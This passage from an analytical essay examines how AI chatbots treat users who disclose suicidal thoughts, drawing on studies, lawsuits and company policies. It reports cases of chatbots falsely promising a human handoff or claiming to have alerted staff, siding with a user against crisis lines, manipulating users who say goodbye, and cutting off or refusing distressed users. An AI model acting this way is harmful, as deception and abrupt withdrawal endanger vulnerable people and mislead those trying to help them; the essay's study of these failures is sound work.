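A new chat begins without the text of the old one unless the product has stored something from it. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how a model could respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. The safety summaries it described nine months later partly solve this by carrying a warning into later chats.

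That warning could cause a new break. Someone who recovered overnight might ask an ordinary question the next day and get a guarded answer because of what they said the evening before. OpenAI tested whether the summaries made everyday chats worse and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. That is encouraging, but the result may not hold for the first morning after a crisis.

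Users dislike it when an assistant forgets what they have told it. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, one participant said that ChatGPT often did this and that it made them feel worse. Another complained that the chatbot repeated its earlier answers instead of picking up where they had left off. Four in five participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and those who received more of them also reported more bad outcomes after their conversations. The study doesn't show which came first, and someone who is getting worse may find every reply generic.

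More memory also carries a privacy risk. Many people confide in a chatbot because they expect that nobody will find out, but a partner or parent with access to the phone might read a stored note about a suicidal evening. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* proposes summaries that users can inspect, correct and delete. That would suit Dana, who could keep the plan and delete the rest.

### A model that stopped inviting people to go on

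Withdrawal is harder to observe than a refusal or a cap, because no single reply ends the help. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 43 US mental health professionals, three still in training, to play clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

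There were five fictional clients. For each one, the researchers prepared seven statements, and each statement introduced one established risk factor for suicidal thoughts and behaviour:

- a past stay in a psychiatric hospital
- a past suicide attempt
- past suicidal thoughts
- past self-injury without suicidal intent
- hopelessness
- a diagnosis of depression
- a stressful life event

The order differed from client to client. Participants put each statement into their own words, sent it, and judged the reply before going on to the next. They recorded whether the reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific place to contact, and invited the person to keep talking about the problem. This produced 829 annotated replies.

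Only 14% of the replies contained an invitation to continue. Judd and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the chance of an invitation changed as the conversation went on, counting each message and its reply as one turn. When the latest message disclosed self-injury, the predicted rate by the seventh turn was 0.8% (margin of error 0.1% to 3.5%), which was 16% of the rate on the first turn.

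Together these figures imply that about 5% of first-turn replies invited the person to go on. Out of 1,000 such replies at each stage, that is roughly 50 at the start of a conversation and 8 at the end. The relative fall is steep, but the low starting rate is at least as worrying, because most people who disclosed self-injury to this model would have received no invitation at any stage.

Over the same seven turns, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk, with the odds rising by 62% about every two turns. It acknowledged past suicidal thoughts only 27% of the time on the first turn, and at that rate would do so around 61% of the time by the seventh. Nearly all the replies expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific place to contact.

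A typical late reply was therefore kind, recognised the danger, told the person to talk to somebody, and stopped there. The later replies would have scored higher than the early ones on a test that measured only warmth and recognition of risk.

Judd and colleagues studied one model and say that the rates may not apply to others. They used five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors. Only one person judged each reply, and nobody in the study was actually in crisis. Every turn added another risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of growing risk from the effect of a longer conversation. The model might also have stopped inviting people to continue after seven harmless messages. Testing harmless conversations of the same length would have helped to settle this.

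An invitation to keep talking probably matters little to many users, because the box for the next message is still on the screen. But a person who is afraid of being a burden may take a reply that ends with "please talk to somebody" as a sign to stop.

### Newer models usually offer to stay

Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots a year later. After the user declined outside help, 14 of them offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies, and some did so every time. This suggests that OLMo-2-32b's reluctance is not typical of current models.

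The users in the two studies said different things, however. Judd's fictional clients stated facts about themselves and never asked the model to stay. Nepal's simulated user declined help with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you," and the natural reply to that is an offer to keep talking. A current model might still withdraw from someone who doesn't ask it to stay, and many people who feel like a burden wouldn't ask.

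Nepal and colleagues also accessed the models through a programming interface, without company instructions. Consumer products may add those instructions and their own safety layers. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 told the user, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." A model can't guarantee that in a product with a usage cap. The promise could make a cutoff worse, because it gives the user a reason not to look for anyone else.

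Even without those layers, 407 of the 41,450 replies, or about 1%, contained no text. The researchers reasonably excluded them from their analysis of what the replies said, but for a user who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, a blank reply also breaks off the conversation.

### How people describe being cut off

The early accounts concern products that companies have since replaced. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health, most of whom used Pi. Most described good effects, and some called them life-changing. A majority had also run into safety measures that disrupted the conversation, such as scripted warnings or redirection to a professional.

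An 18-year-old in Britain said that when the chatbot rejects you, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people." A woman in the Czech Republic told her chatbot that calling the local crisis line hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional, and she had to argue with it to get any sympathy. An American didn't know why the system had flagged their message, and began to avoid anything that might be flagged again.

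The American's response should concern developers most. People who learn which words end a conversation may keep using the assistant but avoid those words. If they do, the filter will have made their disclosures harder to recognise, and the company will record fewer of them.

*Navigating self-injury in a digital world* (Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues, 2026) describes similar experiences from interviews with 21 people aged 14 to 18, all of whom had recently injured themselves. One had tried several therapy chatbots, which wouldn't continue once she brought up self-injury, although she said "sometimes I need to talk about it." Another wanted help with her own situation in a very intense moment and was told to confide in a friend or keep a journal, which she had heard many times before. Others found ChatGPT useful, and one called it "more personable than the 988 helpline."

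Ramirez and colleagues think part of the problem comes from safety tests that treat self-injury as a sign of imminent suicide. Their participants injured themselves for various reasons, and some said they did it to avoid acting on suicidal thoughts. Judd's results are consistent with this, since assistants gave fewer invitations to continue in response to self-injury than to any other risk factor, although the difference from hopelessness was not statistically significant. Ramirez's interviews ended in April 2025, before GPT-5, and excluded young people at severe risk of suicide.

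For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues asked 53 American adults to write about a time they had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Only four had done so because of active suicidal thoughts. Nearly four in five were satisfied with the conversation. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. One person, who gave up and went to sleep, complained that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline."

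Satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and the researchers had no chat logs to compare with people's memories. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline in any crisis, which makes the absence of any helpline calls less surprising.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, named the problem "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm," meaning psychological harm from a safety measure that suddenly ends an emotional conversation. They compare it to a therapist leaving without a transition, and they suggest that an assistant should acknowledge the person, explain the limit as its own and agree on a next step. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and one anonymous social network post. They present their remedy as a hypothesis for others to test.

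*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of patients in general practice, reports three whose suicidal thoughts had intensified after exchanges with chatbots. Several patients had found the replies dismissive. The audit notes that anxiety and depression can make people quicker to perceive rejection, so a reply that another reader would find neutral might have hurt them. That sensitivity doesn't excuse a careless reply, because anxious or depressed people are the most likely to make these disclosures. With three patients and no comparison group, the audit can't establish whether the chatbots caused the change.

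None of these studies randomly assigned users to abrupt or gentler endings. Many people dislike being cut off, and some describe it as rejection, but we don't know how often it leads to serious harm. Researchers could learn more by testing different endings on volunteers who are upset about something less dangerous than a suicidal crisis.

### People who were glad of a referral

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* gives little sign that users want assistants to stop suggesting other help. Of its participants, 89.1% had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support, and a large majority of those approved of it, while few objected. The study gives the approval rate as 97.9% in one place and between 72% and 87% in another, perhaps because the higher figure includes people who thought it depended on the situation.

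One woman interviewed by Siddals and colleagues said that Pi encouraged her to talk to her therapist whenever things got too dark, and she valued that Pi and her therapist agreed. A 60-year-old man said that talking to the chatbot had helped him start therapy. In Ajmani and colleagues' study, 20% of respondents sought professional care after the conversation and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One respondent had been desperate at night, calmed down with the chatbot's help, and rang their regular therapist in the morning. They called it a "life-saving bridge."

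These people still had someone to talk to while they decided what to do about the suggestion. The Czech woman and the respondent who went to sleep got the suggestion repeatedly, in place of the conversation they had come for. With so few accounts, other explanations are possible. For example, a referral to a therapist one already likes is much easier to accept than a referral to a stranger on a helpline. But if the difference was having someone to talk to, the assistant could give Dana a crisis number at turn 30 without harming her, provided it also helped her write to Jo.

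## Should the assistant stay in the conversation or end it?

Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt after weeks of talking to ChatGPT, is asking a California court to order that ChatGPT automatically end a conversation "when self-harm or suicide methods are discussed" (Tech Justice Law, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*). That is nearly the opposite of what Dana needed at turn 30. The Raines also want these conversations to end automatically, along with age checks for all users and parental controls for minors, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

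Elsewhere in the same complaint, Lines's lawyers ask for termination "for self-harm content", which would have ended Dana's conversation at turn 5, when she disclosed. Under the narrower wording, the conversation might have continued until she mentioned what was in the flat, which is when a safety plan becomes most useful. The lawyers also ask for the assistant to refuse questions about methods in a way no user can get around. Those refusals would already block dangerous instructions, so ending the whole conversation must be meant to prevent something else.

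### What the plaintiffs want to prevent

One fear is that an assistant that stays in the conversation will encourage the user to self-harm. In the Raines' case, Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, objects in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT did not disengage even as the flags increased tenfold. The counts alone don't show encouragement, because a reply urging Adam to ring a crisis line would also mention suicide. But they suggest that the company had hundreds of chances to notice that something was wrong.

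The other fear is that the user will come to depend on the assistant. Lines alleges that his use grew from once or twice a month to several times a week, and that ChatGPT told him it was with him "forever and always". It also allegedly kept ending replies with questions, such as whether he wanted to talk about what an experience meant. His lawyers say OpenAI designed these questions to keep him engaged. But Judd and colleagues counted invitations to go on talking as a good sign and found too few of them. Both views can be right, because an invitation to continue can help someone who has just admitted to self-injury but strengthen the delusion of someone who thinks he is Jesus Christ.

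Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* summarises studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that lend some support, beyond the lawsuits, to the worry about dependence. Most people did not form emotional relationships with ChatGPT. Among the minority who did, heavy use was associated with loneliness, less socialising and emotional dependence. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely.

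Automatic termination might have interrupted the worst of what Lines describes. But he says he told ChatGPT he was the "son of man" on 1 March and attempted suicide on 28 March, and much of what he quotes from the weeks between is about religion. A rule triggered by talk of self-harm could have missed most of that. He also doesn't say what should happen after a conversation ends. If the user can open a new chat at once, the interruption lasts only a few seconds, but otherwise they lose the assistant altogether when they may have nobody else.

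### Is it dangerous to talk about suicide?

Research on asking people about suicide suggests that talking about it is not itself dangerous, which weakens the case for ending a conversation as soon as the subject comes up. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies of adults and adolescents. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them. In a trial at six high schools in New York State, Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) gave about half of 2,342 students a survey that included questions about suicide. Two days later, those students were no more distressed or suicidal than the rest.

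So the assistant was right to ask Dana directly at turn 5. But these studies covered a few questions from a researcher or clinician, so they are weak evidence about the fourth hour of a conversation with a chatbot. They also don't justify a chatbot agreeing with a person's reasons for dying, because what the assistant says about suicide matters more than whether the subject comes up.

Automatic termination would also punish disclosure, and more users would probably learn to avoid the words that get them flagged.

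### Does liability lead to cut-offs?

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that the lawsuits and new state laws will make all this worse. Companies can't predict which conversations a court will later link to a death, so they will do whatever looks safest legally: push the 988 number at any hint of distress, end the chat, or refuse to discuss mental health at all. The article draws on an essay by law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh. It also draws on the history of social media, where it says pressure over suicide content drove people to places with less support. It offers no measurements of this effect in chatbots.

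Companies have an incentive to make their assistants tell users to seek help as often as possible, because a high count could help them in court. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* relies partly on how often ChatGPT told Adam to seek help, Bloomberg Law reported.

So far, though, the models don't show the pattern Techdirt predicts. If legal pressure were producing unnecessary hotline referrals, newer models should repeat them more. Nepal and colleagues tested two successive versions of each of five chatbots in September 2026, months after California began requiring companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. All five newer versions stopped recommending outside help sooner than the older ones. Almost every first reply contained a referral, but the simulated users had said outright that they wanted to die. The study didn't cover milder distress, where Techdirt expects the most unnecessary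 referrals.

Models don't seem to avoid the subject of suicide and self-harm entirely. In tests Anthropic reported for its Claude 4.5 models, the highest refusal rate for harmless requests related to the subject was 0.075%.

But both sets of tests left out the companies' standing instructions to the model, and a nervous company would probably make its changes in the app, by adding filters or closing accounts. The best evidence for Techdirt's prediction is such a change. Character.AI announced in October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued the company, that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 within a month. The company mentioned questions from regulators and news reports about teenagers, so the lawsuits were at most part of the reason.

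Liability can't explain every cut-off. According to the Raines, ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm from its launch in 2022, long before anyone sued over a death. The effect of liability also depends on what a company is liable for. A company that could be sued for abandoning Dana halfway through a safety plan would have a reason not to cut her off, but Techdirt assumes that only talking is legally risky.

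Techdirt proposes a legal shield for companies that offer thoughtful mental health support. It cites a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said the app had helped them avoid suicide. That is about 3%, by their own report and without a comparison group, but if even some of them were right, losing that support would be serious. However, companies also make money when people keep talking. The plaintiffs blame that incentive for what happened to them, and a broad shield would weaken liability, one of the few checks on it. A shield that covered careful conversation but not encouragement of suicide would be easier to defend, though lawyers would dispute which conversations qualified.

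### When Claude may end a chat

Anthropic has given Claude a way to end conversations, but Claude is not supposed to use it when users "might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others". Anthropic's announcement still contained that exception in late October 2026. The feature began with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic built it mainly because the company is unsure whether its models have interests that matter morally. Anthropic describes it as a last resort for persistent abuse or harmful requests, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Claude can also end a chat if the user asks it to.

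If Claude ends a chat, the user can immediately start another, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This restricts the user much less than a usage cap or a closed account would. But for someone who has just confided in Claude, a notice that it has ended the chat might hurt more than a cap would, because it looks like a decision about them.

Outsiders can no longer easily check what Claude is told about ending conversations. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the instructions that Anthropic publishes for successive models. Those for Claude Fable 5 let it end an abusive chat after one warning, but those for Fable 5.1 don't mention the feature. When Willison asked the model, its reply described rules for ending chats and attributed them to unpublished instructions. A model's account of its own instructions isn't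 fully reliable, and the part Willison quotes doesn't mention people at risk. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the rule.

The exception has become more important since October 2026, when Anthropic banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reported that the ban is enforced mainly by ending the conversation. The company told users that the ban applies only in extreme cases where the cruelty has "no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). But people in crisis can be vicious to anyone trying to help them, and a long stream of insults from them may be hard to tell from cruelty for its own sake.

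The word "imminent" could also exclude some users who are at risk. Dana said she didn't expect to act within the hour, so a strict reader might decide that the exception doesn't cover her. The words "might be" suggest a broader exception, and the safer reading is that any recent disclosure rules out ending the chat for abuse.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also prohibits asking for methods of suicide or self-harm, and the company may limit or close the accounts of people who break its rules. Someone in crisis could break this rule with one desperate question. Refusing to answer is plainly right, but closing the account that night would be a much harsher response to someone who had just shown how much danger they were in.

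### Refusing a request without leaving the person

Treating refusing a request and leaving a person as separate acts resolves much of the dispute. A pharmacist can decline to hand over a medicine and still ask the customer if they are all right. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page of standing instructions, takes this approach. When someone in distress asks for information they could use to hurt themselves, Claude should withhold it and "instead address the underlying emotional distress". But the same instructions also include a general remark that, if a conversation feels risky, "saying less and giving shorter replies is safer". Following that remark with Dana would produce the kind of withdrawal Judd and colleagues observed.

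An assistant that stays risks becoming the person's only support. Nepal and colleagues found that, across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80). Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral after one refusal. An assistant that stays with Dana should therefore keep mentioning Jo, even if Dana would rather talk only to the assistant.

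Refusing dangerous requests also doesn't help once the assistant has begun to agree that the person should die. In that case, it makes sense to stop the model, but the company could continue the conversation with a model that handles the situation better. Anthropic has tested something close to this by having newer Claude models continue real conversations about suicide and other struggles, which older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 replied appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. A failure rate of one in eleven is still too high for conversations like these, though later models may do better.

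Another proposal is for the assistant to stay only until a human takes over. Techdirt favours a version in which AI detects the risk and trained people step in. This would answer most objections on both sides, but it would require a large staff. If each of the 1.35 million users a week in NPR's estimate for ChatGPT needed half an hour, OpenAI would need almost 17,000 counsellors, each talking for 40 hours a week without a break. Even if half the cases were false alarms, it would need more than 8,000. Human takeover is therefore more realistic for the most dangerous conversations than for every disclosure.

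A limit on session length would reduce dependence and prevent some of the very long conversations in which safeguards weaken. Character.AI used one as a temporary step, starting at two hours a day for minors. But a hard limit applies however much danger the user is in, so it would cut Dana off just as a usage cap does. A company can also address the weakening safeguards directly. In long conversations, for example, Anthropic sometimes adds a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. The user may not see this reminder.

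### Letting the user go

An assistant that stays must still let the user leave, and some products make leaving harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having a language model play users who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret, and some ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, did this in none of its 200 replies, so companies can choose to avoid such manipulation.

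Manipulative replies to a goodbye can also keep people in the conversation. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When it said that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Curiosity helped to explain both increases. Enjoyment didn't explain why people carried on, and anger at the manipulative replies led them to write more but didn't account for their staying longer. About three-quarters of a sample of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. The HBS AI Institute's later summary, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that people were less likely to stay out of curiosity when they sensed manipulation.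 None of the participants was in crisis, and someone who feels like a burden may find it harder to ignore a chatbot that claims to need them.

This creates a problem for Dana's assistant. Suppose she says goodnight at turn 20, before they have talked about making the flat safer. The assistant still has something important to tell her, but "Before you go, there's one more thing" is almost word for word the most effective line in the experiment. That line manipulates the user by holding something back so that they have to stay to hear it. The assistant can instead say everything in one message and end with goodnight. It can tell her that it would help to put some distance between herself and the things she mentioned, that Jo is there to text, and which number to call if the night gets worse. That would also fit Anthropic's instruction to Opus 5 not to "try to elicit another turn" from someone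 who is ready to go. If Dana seemed to be in immediate danger, the need to ask her directly about her safety would justify breaking that rule.

Users often leave without saying goodbye. In the three sets of real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, users said goodbye only 12% to 23% of the time. An assistant that saves its most useful advice for the end will usually be too late to give it.

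### What would change the answer for adults and for minors

For adults, the choice depends mainly on whether staying in the conversation or ending it causes serious harm more often. Suppose the assistant would encourage suicide in 10 of 1,000 crisis conversations. A rule that ended every conversation when the user disclosed the crisis would prevent at most those 10 cases. If being cut off seriously harmed one in 50 of the other users, the rule would also cause about 20 equally serious cases. But if the assistant would encourage suicide in 100 of the 1,000 conversations, the rule would prevent up to 100 cases and cause about 18. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The delusional conversations described earlier, in which chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases, look more like the second situation. Ordinary conversations with current models are probably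 closer to the first.

On this evidence, the best rule for adults is to stay after a disclosure and step in when the assistant's own replies become dangerous. This would protect someone in Lines's position without cutting off someone in Dana's. The case for automatic termination would be stronger if researchers found that people who are cut off usually turn to a friend or a crisis line, and weaker if most of those people told nobody or moved to a less careful chatbot.

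Minors are more vulnerable to a chatbot's influence, and they usually have adults who are responsible for them. Ending a child's conversation and alerting a parent who arrives within minutes would be very different from leaving the child alone with a phone number. Whether it would be better depends on the parent, since some children are in danger at home or confide in a chatbot because they fear their parents' reaction. If most alerts led to help and few to punishment or worse, the case for ending a minor's conversation early would be strong. But companies would need to know this before building the rule, and they would need a way to recognise minors who don't admit their age.

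The evidence on minors mostly concerns what assistants write. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17 and found that it offered crisis resources and held firm when the users pushed back or tried to change the subject. This is hard to reconcile with Nepal and colleagues' finding that Claude models rarely repeated a referral. The difference may be because Common Sense Media tested the actual app and website, where Anthropic adds its own instructions and crisis banner.

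Claude's users are supposed to be at least 18. If someone mentions being younger, Anthropic's systems flag the conversation for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A company may reasonably bar children from its product, but a 16-year-old may mention their age in the same message as their suicidal thoughts, and closing the account that night would cut them off because they gave their age. The company can keep its age limit and still wait to close the account until the crisis has passed or an adult is with them.

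## What makes a referral or a handoff good?

An assistant that keeps talking with Dana still has to help her reach somebody else, because it can't come to the flat and shouldn't become the only one she tells. Counting referrals, as OpenAI did in *Raine* when it cited more than 100, doesn't show whether any of them could have worked. A tester would have to check several things separately for each referral.

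| Part of a good referral | What a tester would check | How it could fail for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Right service | It handles this kind of problem | She gets a list of therapists when she needs someone tonight |
| Right country | The number works where the user is | The number is for a line abroad |
| Open now | Somebody is on duty at this hour | The line closed at ten |
| Preferred means | The user can call, text or chat, as they prefer | It takes only phone calls, and she can't face speaking |
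| Explained | The user knows who will answer and what they may do | She hangs up when the counsellor asks where she is |
| Agreed to | The user has said they are willing to try it | She dismisses the card |
| Checked afterwards | The assistant asks whether anyone answered and whether it helped | It assumes that she called |

A referral can fail because just one of its seven parts goes wrong. If each part went right nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all seven would go right in only 48% of referrals.

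Some chatbots have given users emergency numbers that may not work in their country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test in which researchers sent 29 chatbots increasingly alarming messages. Most gave American emergency numbers without being told where the user was. According to Scienceline, only five of the 29 were general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so the result is weak evidence about those models.

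A directory can fix much of this. OpenAI now takes its helpline details from ThroughLine, a company that lists more than 1,500 services in over 170 countries and matches them to the user's location. With an average of about nine services per country, some users will have little choice. Someone still has to explain the service to a frightened person and find out whether they are willing to use it.

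### Cold referrals and warm handoffs

A cold referral leaves most of that work to the user. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can backfire, especially when someone wasn't looking for a hotline or has had a bad experience with one. It gives the example of a teenager who opens up for the first time, feels dismissed by a standard helpline message and becomes less willing to seek help again. This harm is plausible for chatbots, but the study cited for it doesn't establish that, because it looked at people's internet searches after online mental health screening.

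They instead propose modelling assistants on "community helpers", such as teachers, religious leaders and peers who have learned to recognise a crisis, calm the person and connect them to care. They quote a 1971 article on this approach, which opposed routine formal referral and looked instead for "the well-trodden paths in the community" that people already use. For Dana, that probably means going to Jo. The idea is sensible, although two of the authors work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention and several have worked for Microsoft, so they have some interest in it.

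There is little evidence on how many people act on each kind of referral. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, some people turned to professionals or people they knew after talking to a chatbot, but none reported contacting a helpline. The closest evidence on warmer referrals comes from the hospital studies. VA patients who got a safety plan and follow-up calls were more likely to attend a mental health appointment. But many of the ED-SAFE patients who were offered calls never completed a call, even though staff phoned them.

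None of those studies compared a phone number alone with a warm handoff among similar people. A company could make that comparison without withholding a number from anyone. It could show some users the usual card and offer others the card plus help preparing for the call, then ask both groups whether they reached somebody.

The assistant can make a referral warmer even without a link to the crisis line. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest practising the call with the user and staying supportive while the referral is under way. For Dana, that might mean keeping her company while she waits on hold. The assistant could also draft something for her to read out or paste into a text:

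> I've been thinking about suicide for weeks, and tonight is worse. I'm at home alone, and there are things here I'd be safer without. I have half a safety plan and I'd like help with the rest.

This gives the counsellor what they need to begin, and Dana doesn't have to tell the whole story again. She reads it all before deciding whether to send it, so the counsellor learns only what she has agreed to share. Reading and deciding take some effort, though, and a person in a worse state might not manage it.

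### The human who never took over

Zane Shamblin, 23, had recently finished a master's degree in Texas when he died by suicide in July 2025. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reported on the case for CNN in *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, using his chat logs and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI. In early July, after he wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT replied that it was "letting a human take over from here", someone trained to support him. When he asked whether it could really do that, it said that it couldn't, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy".

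On his last night, he talked to ChatGPT for more than four and a half hours. Near the end, it again promised that a human would take over. It gave a crisis number only after he had repeated his goodbye. When he sent the goodbye once more, it went back to praising him. One of the family's lawyers thinks it highly unlikely that he called the number.

McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, lists the false handoff as one of the grounds for the claim that OpenAI deliberately aided his suicide. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the lawsuit and had updated ChatGPT in October to respond better to distress.

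A false handoff is worse than none because it gives the user a reason to stop looking for help. A user whom the assistant refuses at least knows to try elsewhere, but one who thinks a trained human is about to join the chat will probably wait, as De Long may have done. When nobody comes, they may conclude that even the professionals didn't want to talk to them. The promise can also mislead other helpers. If Dana told Jo that a counsellor was taking over, Jo might go back to sleep.

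Suppose that 30 of 100 users would contact somebody else that night if they got no handoff message, but only 10 would if a message falsely promised that a human was coming. The false promise would then keep 20 people from help they would otherwise have found. These numbers are invented, and the promise might help a few users get through the worst minutes. But an honest message could comfort them too, without stopping them from calling a friend.

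Shamblin may not have waited for anyone on the last night, since ChatGPT had already told him that it couldn't bring in a human. But that earlier exchange could have done harm in another way, because a user who has caught the assistant in one empty promise has less reason to trust its next referral, even if it includes a real phone number.

Allan Brooks, another plaintiff in the coordinated cases, alleges a false handoff that did not involve a suicidal crisis. *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o*, published in the Daily Citizen by the campaign group Focus on the Family, relays his lawyers' account. After he recovered from a delusion, Brooks told ChatGPT to report its behaviour to OpenAI's safety team. It allegedly replied that it had alerted employees, though it had no way to contact them.

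If the message Shamblin received was a stock text, as ChatGPT told him, OpenAI could delete it. Brooks's allegation suggests that models may also invent handoffs in their own words, which is harder to prevent. In either case, users should see a promise of a human only after the software has confirmed that one is available.

### Siding with the user against hotlines

In *Carrier*, ChatGPT allegedly suggested a real service and then spoke against it. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed for her mother in 2026, accepts that ChatGPT replied appropriately when Carrier first mentioned suicidal thoughts in March 2024. ChatGPT encouraged her to contact someone she trusted, call a helpline, consider therapy and make a safety plan.

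According to the complaint, GPT-4o later suggested a crisis line, and Carrier objected that all such lines do is "call the cops on you or hang up on you". GPT-4o allegedly agreed, writing that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" for people like her, that she deserved real support and "not cold scripts", and that it wouldn't push the idea that night.

Parts of that reply are defensible. A good listener might well have believed her and stopped arguing, and repeating the number could have driven her away. But GPT-4o went beyond accepting her view of crisis lines and warned her against them, and the complaint quotes nothing from this reply that suggests another person she could turn to. If she wouldn't use a crisis line, the assistant needed to look for help she would accept.

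According to the complaint, GPT-4o gave her a crisis number again and told her to reach out to someone, but it kept ending its messages by encouraging her to stay and talk. An invitation to stay can help a referral if it points her towards another person, as in "Keep this chat open while you ring your friend." GPT-4o allegedly wrote "Stay and keep talking to me" around the same time, which competes with the referral because it offers the chatbot instead.

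On Carrier's last day, a friend was on her way to visit when she found her bus pass had expired. The friend offered to take a taxi, but Carrier didn't want to inconvenience her and told her not to come. It's unclear from the complaint whether Carrier told ChatGPT about this. If an assistant had asked who could be with Carrier that evening, it might have learned about the friend and could then have encouraged Carrier to accept the offer.

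### What products could hand over in late 2026

The features that OpenAI and Google describe either leave the user to make contact or tell another person very little.

| Feature | Who makes contact | What the other person learns from the company | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline card in ChatGPT | The user | Nothing from the conversation | The user's, by choosing to make contact |
| Helpline card in Gemini | The user | Google's announcement mentions nothing | The user's, by choosing to make contact |
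| Trusted contact in ChatGPT | OpenAI, after human review | That suicide came up in a worrying way | The user's and the contact's, in advance |
| Parental alert in ChatGPT | OpenAI | That a teenager shows signs of acute distress | Depends on an earlier link between the family's accounts |

OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that counsellors can't see the user's account and that OpenAI doesn't share conversations with crisis lines. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, April 2026) announced a card like ChatGPT's for Google's Gemini. With one touch, the user can call, text or chat with a hotline or visit its website, and the card stays available for the rest of the conversation. Neither document says how many people use the card it describes, and a tap wouldn't prove that anyone had answered.

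The chat button on Gemini's card is the closest of these features to a live link, because the user may reach a counsellor within moments. But the counsellor wouldn't know about Jo or the half-finished plan. Neither company describes a feature that brings a counsellor into the existing conversation. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* asks for more, listing a warm handoff to services such as 988 among the "non-negotiable lines" for companies that offer AI to young people.

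OpenAI's trusted contact feature, announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026), can involve someone the user already knows. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, within an hour if they can, and decide whether to alert the contact.

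The alert ChatGPT sends to a user's trusted contact asks them to check in, but it includes no details or transcripts. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that contacts aren't responsible for keeping the person safe, and that users shouldn't rely on the feature alone because a contact may not be available.

Suppose Dana had nominated Jo months ago. If OpenAI's system flagged Dana's disclosure at 11:40, Jo might get the alert by about 12:40. Unlike anything the assistant could do itself, the alert would reach her even if a usage cap had already ended the chat. It would also be clearer than the hint the veteran texted to a relative, since it mentions suicide outright. But Jo could be asleep, and she wouldn't learn that the flat still contained things Dana would be safer without.

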